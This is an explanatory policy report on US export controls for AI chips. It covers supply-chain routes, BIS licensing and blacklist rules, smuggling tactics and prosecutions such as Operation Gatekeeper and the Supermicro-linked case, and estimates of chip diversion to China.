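# Preventive and reactive export controls on AI chips: blacklists, certified sellers and prescreened shippers

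## How AI chips are sold, shipped and controlled

AI chips are processors that perform the many parallel calculations behind artificial intelligence models. American companies, especially NVIDIA, design most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence (government permission for a particular shipment) before sending such chips to China, and for most of that time officials have treated denial as the default. Chips still reach Chinese buyers through resellers, third countries and front companies (firms that buy in their own name to hide the real buyer). This is called diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer, place or use that the export rules forbid.

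Governments can deal with diversion through reactive or preventive controls. Reactive controls allow trade with everyone except parties whom officials have already identified as a risk, while preventive controls allow only the parties or transactions that officials have approved beforehand. How well either can work depends on how a chip gets from its designer to the building where it runs, and on what each firm along the way can know.

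### The route of one server

A common type of AI server holds eight chips. *From Reaction to Strategy*, a commentary by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the price of a leading 2023 chip at about $40,000. At that price, the eight chips cost about $320,000, not counting the rest of the machine.

NVIDIA, for example, designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to other companies. In its annual report, NVIDIA (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that make its silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers, and firms such as Hon Hai and Wistron as the contractors that assemble, test and package the finished products. Few companies are involved at this stage, and NVIDIA knows what it has ordered from each.

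NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers (original equipment manufacturers, or OEMs), system integrators and distributors. NVIDIA knows which of them bought the eight chips. It may know much more if the final customer is a large cloud company, because its engineers help such customers design their systems. If the chips are going into a server maker's general stock, NVIDIA must rely on what the server maker later reports.

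The server maker mounts the chips on a board, adds the other components and sells the machine. It knows the configuration, the name on the order and the delivery address. When the buyer runs its own data centre, the server maker can ask to see the site. A machine sold to a distributor may sit in a warehouse before anyone has a final customer in mind. The distributor then sells it to a reseller, which is often the only seller that deals with the final buyer. The reseller may have much less money than NVIDIA or the server maker to spend on finding out who that buyer is.

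A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, now takes the crate. The forwarder sees the paperwork: sender, recipient, description of the goods, declared value and route. It does not normally open the box, so a false description can go undetected. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's guide to recent prosecutions, describes one alleged network that put an invented brand on controlled chips and declared them as "adapters". But the forwarder may also be the first outsider to learn that a crate bound for Singapore will continue somewhere else. Banks see who pays, and the guide lists payment from a company not named on the shipping documents as one of the warning signs they should look for.

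The route ends at the data centre. Its operator knows whether the server arrived, whether there is enough power and cooling to run it, and who logs in. Knowing who logs in matters because the operator can rent the server's computing power to a customer in another country. The chip then stays at the location listed in the paperwork, but it is used by someone whom no seller on the route has met.

Each firm in the supply chain knows the firms it buys from and sells to, and relies on them for information about the rest. A front company therefore has to deceive only the firm that sells to it, because that firm passes the false information to those further up the chain.

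### Why chips are easier to move than chipmaking machines

Export controls on other parts of the semiconductor industry are evaded much less than those on AI chips. CSIS compares chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are built by the Dutch company ASML and print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. NVIDIA shipped over a million leading-edge chips in 2023, and 609 of them fit into a single freight box. ASML sold 53 EUV machines that year. Harithas puts the price of each at $350 million and reports that one machine fills 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates. He finds far less evidence of machines being smuggled than of chips, which smugglers have reportedly moved in bulk orders worth more than $100 million.

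Chips are easier to smuggle than lithography machines mainly because they can be moved in small lots. A lithography machine is usable only as a whole, but a smuggler can start with one server or one box of chips and repeat whatever works. Price and bulk explain less of the difference. On the CSIS figures, one box of chips is worth about $24 million, and between 14 and 15 boxes, or some 8,750 chips, would match the price of one machine.

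Support after the sale matters at least as much. An EUV machine needs its maker's help to be installed and kept running, so the maker still knows where it is, whereas a chip can run for years without a visit from anyone at NVIDIA. Inspectors could also check 53 machines a year one by one, but not a million chips.

The comparison is based on single chips as NVIDIA sold them in 2023. The company now says its data centre products typically come as rack-scale systems, subsystems or modules, and a full rack is much harder to move unnoticed than a box of loose processors. This probably narrows the gap for the newest equipment, though a rack is still far less than 13 truckloads.

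Harithas concludes that controls on chips can at best raise China's costs in the short run, and that enforcement should concentrate on chipmaking equipment. One can accept the comparison between chips and equipment without accepting that conclusion. If chips lack the maintenance visits that help keep track of lithography machines, a government that wants to control chips needs a substitute, such as a check on the buyer, a check on the shipper or a signal from the chip itself.

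### The legal pieces

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. It learns of possible violations from its inspections abroad, cargo that officers detain at ports, and whistleblowers. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026.

The regulations cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a server is sent from California to Singapore, that is an export. If its owner then sends it to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if a Malaysian company sells it to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer. American law applies to all three. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the rules cover a server containing those chips even if it ships directly from Taiwan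 to Thailand.

Any of these movements may need a licence, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Some movements qualify instead for a licence exception, which lets a company proceed without applying if it meets the stated conditions.

For chips, the first of these depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2022 rule combined a TPP threshold of 4,800 with a threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA promptly designed the A800 and H800 to fall just under the second threshold. In October 2023, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts, BIS dropped that threshold, extended the controls to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area.

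The remaining conditions are easiest to see with the server:

- A destination control depends on the country. A server bound for Beijing needs a licence whoever has ordered it.
- An end-user control depends on the recipient. A server for the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needs a licence too, and has done since November 2023. BIS confirmed this in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether the requirement still held.
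- An end-use control depends on the purpose. Since November 2026 a seller has needed a licence for a server anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use the machine to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

Rules based on destination are the easiest for a seller to apply, because the order form shows the destination. Rules based on the end user are harder, because the seller has to find out who owns the customer. Rules based on the end use are the hardest, because the seller has to predict what the customer will do.

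Because of that difficulty, much depends on the word "knowledge". BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, part of the regulations, defines it broadly. As quoted by GW Thompson Law, the definition includes "reason to know" and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists. Officials may infer that awareness from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. Lawyers writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement stress that awareness of a high probability is an equal alternative to actual knowledge, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

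What counts as knowledge is debatable. In a case against Unisol, a camera seller, BIS inferred that Unisol had knowledge because another company had notified it. GW Thompson Law questioned whether an outside tip, which the recipient may never have read, should be enough. BIS publishes lists of warning signs, or "red flags", for sellers. It added eight in December 2024 and issued more on AI chips in May 2025. A company that ignores them risks fines, compulsory audits and the loss of its export licences. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges for wilful or knowing misconduct, and individuals can go to prison.

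The standard still leaves a gap, because a control that depends on knowledge does not cover a seller who asked reasonable questions and received plausible lies from a competent front company. A destination control, by contrast, applies regardless of what the seller believes.

### Whom to bar and whom to admit

According to CSIS, officials can concentrate on "whom to bar" or decide "who gets to play". The practical difference is how officials treat a company they know nothing about.

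Under a purely reactive system, a trading firm registered last month may buy an AI server, because nobody has had time to suspect it. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against two people for allegedly exporting AI chips illegally to China through their California company. According to Morrison Foerster, the company was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. Under a preventive system, such a firm cannot buy until it has convinced someone that it is genuine. This shifts the burden of proof from the government to the trader, for honest newcomers as well as dishonest ones.

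Officials who rely on a blacklist therefore let through offenders they have not yet found, while those who require approval first delay lawful buyers they have not yet checked. Officials can also approve the wrong companies, since an applicant may lie or later change its plans.

BIS could also approve sellers and shippers instead of buyers. Harithas proposes a market of certified sellers, digital waybills (electronic shipping documents) to make fraud harder, and preapproved logistics providers who must tell BIS when a shipment does not arrive on time. The newly registered firm could still order chips, but only from a seller and through a carrier that BIS had already examined.

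No government runs a purely preventive or purely reactive system. The American "ban" on chip sales to China, as newspapers call it, is a preventive control. Exporters need a licence, which officials have mostly intended to refuse, but officials can approve sales without repealing the requirement. In August 2025 they licensed some sales of the H20, a chip that NVIDIA sold in China, and the company earned about $60 million from them. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 and its equivalents. NVIDIA received a licence for small quantities the next month, but had earned nothing from H200 sales under the new policy when it filed its annual report.

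Sales to much of the rest of the world have been allowed by default. Until November 2026, a company could send our server to Malaysia without a licence if the customer had no Chinese parent and was not on the Entity List (the main BIS blacklist), and the seller did not know of a forbidden use. Any further checks were left to the seller. BIS had tried to change this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that it never enforced. Sales inside the United States still need no export licence, so a front company with an American address can buy the server without one and face the licensing rules only when it ships the server abroad.

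The newest rule combines preventive and reactive controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts US-headquartered companies in those countries, subject to reporting, which in effect approves a whole class of buyers in advance. BIS also warns in it that foreign firms involved in evasion may be put on the Entity List, a reactive control. The separate rule on data centres depends on the seller's knowledge, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also covers changes of use after the original export, even when the company holding the chips had no part in the first sale.

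### The rules in order, 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to make its own.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened the performance thresholds and, by the count of CSIS, extended restrictions to 43 more countries.
- 5 December 2024: BIS published new limits on high-bandwidth memory in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
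- 15 January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes as covering both chips and the most advanced AI models.
- 16 January 2025: BIS set out checks for foundries and chip packagers in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- April 2025: the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.
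- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- 15 January 2026: BIS published its policy of case-by-case review for H200-class sales to China.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences wherever they operate.
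- 19 November 2026: BIS brought in the rules on remote access and the five diversion-risk countries, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

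## How chips have been diverted, and on what scale

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, which Harithas published in April 2024, before any of the AI chip prosecutions described below, divides diversion into four stages. A smuggler obtains the chips (procurement), gets them past customs, gets them out of the port, and then moves them through one or more other countries to hide their destination (transshipment). Harithas lists 11 tactics across these stages and judges how likely each is to escape detection. The largest of the later cases fit this scheme only in part.

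### Four stages and eleven tactics

The table gives Harithas's ratings. A high rating means he expected a smuggler using the tactic to get away with it.

| Stage | Tactic | Likelihood of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Front, shell and dormant companies | Medium to high |
| Procurement | Surplus stock from small resellers and server makers | High |
| Customs | Bribery of officials | High |
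| Customs | Human carriers | Low |
| Customs | Concealment among ordinary goods | Medium to high |
| Customs | Concealment inside electrical products | Medium to high |
| Customs | Disassembly of chips | High |
| Port exit | Small private couriers | Medium to high |
| Port exit | Adding chips to another company's container | High |
| Port exit | Submersible vessels | High |
| Transshipment | Routing through several countries | High |

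Front companies get past sellers' checks because sellers compare a customer's name and owners with company registers and blacklists, and a front company has a clean name and matching papers. If someone becomes suspicious, its owners can close it and open another. Better screening software looks further into ownership and payments, but it cannot correct records that were false from the start.

Small resellers often cannot afford that software or the training to use it. Harithas attributed their failures to a lack of money and experience rather than collusion. However, he doubted that many of the best chips would reach them. NVIDIA's H100, its leading chip in 2023, was so scarce that distributors had none to spare, so he saw the main risk in the gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips that BIS had placed under export controls that October.

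Some of the other tactics could never supply a data centre. Human carriers can carry too few chips. Taking a chip apart usually ruins it, so that method suits someone who wants to copy the design. Submersibles are the most speculative tactic, since Harithas borrowed the idea from the cocaine trade and describes no case in which one carried chips. Bribery and concealment, however, could move working chips in quantity, because customs officers who handle large volumes of cargo rely heavily on the paperwork.

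All these ratings are qualitative judgements that Harithas based on the weak points of the supply chain. He gives no figures for how many shipments officers open or how many smuggled chips they miss. Of his five real examples, two concern cocaine. The others are a man who had 239 computer processors wrapped around his body, a load of integrated circuits hidden under wood pulp, and a Cyprus company that bought components for Russia. The authorities detected all five, so the examples cannot show how often a tactic succeeds.

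Harithas also argues that smugglers become far harder to catch when they combine several tactics and change them at each border. But each border can also add a check, and a consignment with an 80 percent chance of passing each check will pass five independent checks only about a third of the time. The argument works only if each extra step weakens the later checks, for instance because officers in the third country see papers from the second and know nothing of the first. Harithas assumes something similar, since he expects smugglers to seek out the weakest border each time, but he also concedes that one badly forged document can ruin the whole operation.

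He concludes from the ratings that detection gets harder from the first stage to the last, and that governments should act before the chips leave port. The ratings show little of that increase, since buying from a small reseller already scores as high as transshipment. A better reason to act early is that fewer firms and governments have to cooperate while the chips are still in the country of origin. That reason can support his proposals for certified sellers and approved shippers.

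### Straw buyers and false labels

Operation Gatekeeper, as American prosecutors called it, is the case that comes closest to the first two stages. The U.S. Department of Justice announced it in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 4,000 chips at the CSIS price of $40,000 each. They falsified the goods and recipients listed on the shipping papers. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

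Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were in custody and facing charges when the department made its announcement. Gong owns a technology company in New York, and Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. According to the complaint against Gong, his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy for someone they do not name. They allegedly claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where an exporter needed no licence. The complaint alleges that people working for Gong then relabelled the chips in American warehouses with the name of a nonexistent company, and that the export papers described them as generic computer parts.

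Prosecutors allege that Yuan helped to recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and that he agreed to tell them not to mention China. They also allege that he joined discussions about a false story to get equipment released that federal officers had detained.

The buyer check failed first in this case, because the sellers accepted straw purchasers as genuine customers. The shipment check failed next, because a carrier or customs officer who relied on the papers would have taken the chips for ordinary parts. If the charges are right, employees of a logistics company were also among the conspirators. The government seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash.

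The evidence so far supports the scheme, except for where the deception happened. Harithas linked seven of his 11 tactics to human weakness and poor customs infrastructure and expected them mainly in developing countries. In Operation Gatekeeper, much of the alleged deception took place in the United States, before the goods had reached any foreign port, so better scanners in Southeast Asia could not have stopped the purchases or the relabelling.

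Chinese-owned companies in the United States can also buy chips openly, because domestic sales need no export licence. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some of them had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. This is not necessarily diversion, because the later transactions may also be lawful.

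Newer charges describe similar routes. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send chips to China through business contacts in Thailand, according to *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, a CyberScoop article by Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company owner over servers worth more than $300 million. Charges are not proof, but both cases again point to the sale and the onward route as the weak points in the controls.

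### The Supermicro-linked case

Buyer checks rely on the seller wanting to know the truth about the buyer. In a much larger case, prosecutors allege that people on the seller's side helped to hide it.

On 19 March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Fortune (2026) identified Liaw as a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), Chang as its general manager in Taiwan and Sun as a fixer from outside the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), the three are accused of selling servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia and coordinating their shipment to customers in China.

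Press reports all give a figure of about $2.5 billion, but they differ on what it measures. Converge Digest describes it as the value of server purchases tied to the scheme. Fox News reports it as the value of the servers the men allegedly diverted, including $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025. Purchases could exceed diversions, because a company may buy servers as part of a scheme and still keep some of them where it said they would be.

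The indictment also accuses the defendants of using dummy servers to pass inspections meant to confirm that the equipment had arrived. The replicas allegedly stood in for machines already on their way to China.

If the allegations are true, the seller's own staff and the inspection after delivery both failed. Harithas describes no smuggling tactic that covers either failure. In his procurement stage, the smuggler deceives the seller, and the weak sellers are small firms that cannot afford to check. Supermicro is a large manufacturer, and Liaw sat on its board. His report describes collusion only among customs officials, port workers and small couriers. His last stage ends when the chips reach the final buyer, so it does not cover someone who delivers a server to the declared address, shows an inspector a replica, and sends the real server elsewhere.

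Supermicro is not a defendant. According to Converge Digest, the company said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said it was cooperating with the government. Its account may well be correct, but any control that relies on the seller's compliance department would still have a problem, because one of the company's founders is among those accused of evading the rules.

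Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that they include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported after the plea that Liaw denies the charges. He is awaiting trial, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish what Liaw and Chang did, and no court has yet tested the full $2.5 billion figure.

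On 8 December the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), announced a new indictment that adds a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, to the case. According to the fuller account in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Shao, a Chinese citizen whom the department calls a fugitive, allegedly coordinated shipments to China and placed server orders through companies he owns. Prosecutors say this concealed the real customers, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The allegations now include the first tactic on the CSIS list. The front companies allegedly made the orders look legitimate, and people on the seller's side allegedly helped move the servers.

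### Megaspeed

American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which the U.S. Department of Justice released on 17 November 2026, describes the investigation. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers checked Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

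Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and *The New York Times* that Megaspeed was NVIDIA's largest importer in Southeast Asia. The $4.6 billion covers all of Megaspeed's imports, and nobody has publicly established how much of that hardware went on to China.

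C4ADS also found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This matters because from November 2023 Megaspeed would have needed a licence if it had a Chinese parent. The control therefore appears to have failed at the buyer check. Megaspeed was harder to judge than a newly registered front company because it had premises officials could visit and an executive they could interview, and it bought on a scale that a seller might take as a sign of a serious business.

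How the government handled the inquiry is in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the halt followed the lawyer's intervention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, which fits the joint statement's description of a handover. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked the Commerce Secretary whether NVIDIA had contacted investigators and whether officials had halted the inquiry or transferred it. They requested documents and answers by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

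In late November, Megaspeed was under criminal investigation, and no charges against it or NVIDIA had become public. The December indictment puts Megaspeed at the centre of an alleged conspiracy, but the only defendants are Shao, Liaw and Chang.

According to the government's dates, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed some time after the inquiry began, and only once investigators had asked for its records. Officials may have had good reasons not to alert a suspect, but the delay shows that a customer can keep buying while investigators build a case against it. The CSIS scheme leaves out this drawback of reactive control.

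### Estimates of the total

In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Burnham quotes in his article for CyberScoop. The guilty pleas of Hsu and Sun have since established that chips were diverted, but not how many.

The most ambitious estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

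CNAS estimated these figures with a Monte Carlo simulation, a method for calculating a total from uncertain inputs. The researcher gives each input a range of plausible values. A computer then picks a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the range, and the middle result is the median.

The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in various countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and reexport part of what they receive. The second route explains much of why the range is so wide. To use invented numbers, if ten such companies each buy 10,000 chips and send half to China, the total is 50,000. If 20 companies each buy the same number and send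 80 percent, the total is 160,000. Nobody outside the trade knows which numbers are closer to the truth, and running the simulation more times does not help.

CNAS took its inputs from reports where it could. Six news outlets had described large-scale smuggling, including one order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million and another worth $103 million. Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave quantities, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

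The listings are weak evidence for a total, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same chips, and a seller may list chips he only hopes to obtain. The stock on sale in December also differs from a year's imports because it excludes chips that buyers have already installed. The press reports may count some chips twice, since journalists may have spoken to different sellers about the same consignments. CNAS does not present its median estimate as a count of confirmed cases.

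CNAS also argues that developers in China have a motive to smuggle chips. Of 22 notable models that they had built on their own by 2025, and whose hardware was publicly known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This shows strong demand for foreign chips, but it is weaker evidence of smuggling, because developers could also have used chips bought before the controls, chips weak enough to be legal, or rented machines abroad.

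The buyer reportedly paid $120 million for 2,400 chips, or $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Harithas had illustrated the potential profits with a hypothetical black-market price of three times retail, or about $120,000 for the chip alone. One order is limited evidence, but the modest markup suggests that this buyer could have bought elsewhere. So does the claim by several Chinese resellers and start-ups that controlled chips were easy to get.

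CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For inference, the running of finished models, the range was 1 to 30 percent and the median 6 percent. CNAS compared the smuggled chips with Huawei's Ascend chips and the H20s that NVIDIA sold legally. It did not count computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, so smuggled chips' share of all the computing available to those companies would be lower.

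The estimate also covers only 2024. CNAS expected the smuggled share to grow after the government restricted the H20. The licences officials have granted since then tend to reduce that share, because Chinese buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to smuggle them.

C4ADS counted only what it could find in records. In Chinese government documents from July 2025 to January 2026, it identified at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions had bought. Companies without the relevant credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. In Southeast Asian trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

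Together these come to about $15 million, less than a tenth of the sum in the Hsu case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Its university records cover about half a year, and it counted a chip only when a document named it, so it would have missed shipments declared as generic computer parts, like those in the complaint against Gong.

The findings are better evidence about routes. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the eight chips in a typical AI server. This is the small-lot trade that CNAS modelled as its first route. The allegations about Megaspeed look more like the second route, in which a real company places very large orders and only some of the machines stay where they should. Both routes therefore seem to exist, but a single customer on the second can account for more chips than thousands of shipments on the first.

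The later prosecutions provide a rough check on the CNAS range. Supermicro-linked defendants allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of 2025. At $50,000 per chip, those servers would have held about 10,000 chips, which equals the lowest CNAS figure for all of 2024. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different years and newer servers may cost more per chip. But if prosecutors prove the allegation, an annual total as low as 10,000 becomes hard to believe. The court cases don't provide similar support for the upper end of the range.

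### Why court cases do not add up to a total

Seizures and indictments alone can't establish the total value of diverted chips, because they don't show what share of the diversion investigators have found. If investigators have found $3 billion worth of diverted chips, the total is $6 billion if that is half of all diverted chips by value, and $60 billion if it is one twentieth.

The share must also vary with the method. A scheme that involves executives, warehouses and hundreds of millions of dollars leaves emails, payments and witnesses, while one server in a mixed load of electronics leaves very little evidence. Investigators are likely to find more of the large schemes, so the cases that reach court don't represent the rest well.

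Even the known sums should not be added together. The $160 million in the Hsu case includes attempted exports. The $50 million that officers seized in Operation Gatekeeper combines chips with cash. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro-linked case may be a total of purchases, while Megaspeed's $4.6 billion is a total of imports. Since prosecutors now say that Shao ordered servers on Megaspeed's behalf, the last two figures may include some of the same servers.

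Charges also come long after the smuggling begins. The Supermicro-linked scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment, and the first charges came almost two and a half years later. A year with many indictments may therefore reflect heavy smuggling earlier, or more investigators. In a joint statement, the U.S. Department of Justice and the Commerce Department report 17 defendants in six semiconductor investigations under the current administration and an eighteenfold rise in export penalties over the previous one. Both figures measure enforcement, and the penalties cover export cases of every kind. Spending on enforcement is small compared with the trade. The federal government spent $122 million on policing export controls in 2025, according to Burnham's figures in CyberScoop, which is about a twentieth of the sum in the Supermicro-linked case.

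American court cases mainly involve people and goods within reach of American authorities. Hsu, Gong, Yuan, Liaw and Sun were all in the United States when the authorities caught them, whereas Chang and Shao are still at large. Moving a server from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia and then to China may break American law at every step even if the server never passes through the United States, and the people who moved it may never appear in an American court.

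## Blacklisting named firms

BIS can restrict a foreign company's access to American chips by putting it on the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send the company the goods named in its entry then needs a licence. BIS created the list in 1997 to keep goods out of foreign nuclear programmes and later extended it to other threats to American security and foreign policy.

### From suspicion to removal

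Blacklisting a company requires less evidence than convicting one of a crime. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They need not show that it has broken the law. Lying to an inspector or refusing to let one in can be enough. A company can also be listed because its government keeps preventing BIS from carrying out a check.

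BIS cannot blacklist American companies, so it could not have listed Hao Global, the Houston company in Operation Gatekeeper. If a front company has an American address, BIS has to use another tool, such as an order denying the company the right to export, or leave the matter to prosecutors.

The End-User Review Committee decides whom to list. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a company, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. The deadline therefore does not cover the time that investigators need to collect the facts. A majority is enough to add a name, but an agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the President.

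BIS then publishes the new entry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It does not have to give advance notice, which would let the company stock up. From then on, sellers must check whether the company is a party to a deal in any role, including as an intermediary that only receives the goods on the way. They can hardly ever use a licence exception to supply it, and BIS (2025) says its general policy on licence applications for listed companies is a presumption of denial. For AI chips, a listing makes the most difference in countries where the seller would otherwise need no licence.

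The committee can warn sellers individually instead of publishing a listing. An official tells a seller that it needs a licence to sell to a certain buyer because the buyer may be a front for a listed company. The official may do this orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. A warning is quick, but it binds only the sellers who receive it, so the front company can try another seller.

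A listed company can request removal in writing, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours of work. It has to persuade the committee that it has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so one agency can keep a company on the list unless more senior officials overrule it. Removal can still be fast when a company has something to offer. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), a Chinese news report on a removal from the list, says that Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, got BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after it took action.

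### Companies that BIS cannot check

BIS keeps a separate Unverified List for foreign companies whose legitimacy it cannot confirm. It may carry out an end-use check before granting a licence or after a delivery, to find out whether the buyer is genuine and what happened to the goods. It can put the buyer on the Unverified List if the buyer cannot account for the goods, nobody can find the buyer, or the host government does not cooperate. BIS explained in a 2025 rule, reproduced by FR Tracker, that officials may not have enough information at that point to add the buyer to the Entity List.

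Sellers may continue to deal with a company on the Unverified List, but they cannot use licence exceptions for those sales, and they must get a signed statement from the buyer before supplying goods that need no licence. eCFR's *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* requires the buyer to name the end user and the final country, promise not to pass the goods on illegally, and agree to cooperate with checks on any deal from the past five years. A front company that already lies to its sellers would presumably sign a false statement too. BIS removes a company from the list after a satisfactory check.

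Since 2022 BIS has also used the two lists as successive penalties. According to *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, a company goes on the Unverified List if nobody has completed an end-use check within 60 days of the request. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days later, BIS starts the process for the Entity List. Including up to 30 days for the committee's vote, the whole sequence takes about five months, during which the company may still be able to buy. The threat seems to have had some effect, as a BIS official quoted by Communications Daily credited the policy with better Chinese cooperation on the checks. But a completed check is not always reliable, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro-linked case shows.

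### Subsidiaries and hidden owners

An Entity List entry covers the named company and its branches in the same country, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS acknowledged that listed companies could exploit this by creating new foreign companies to buy for them. BIS then had to identify each new company and publish another rule to list it.

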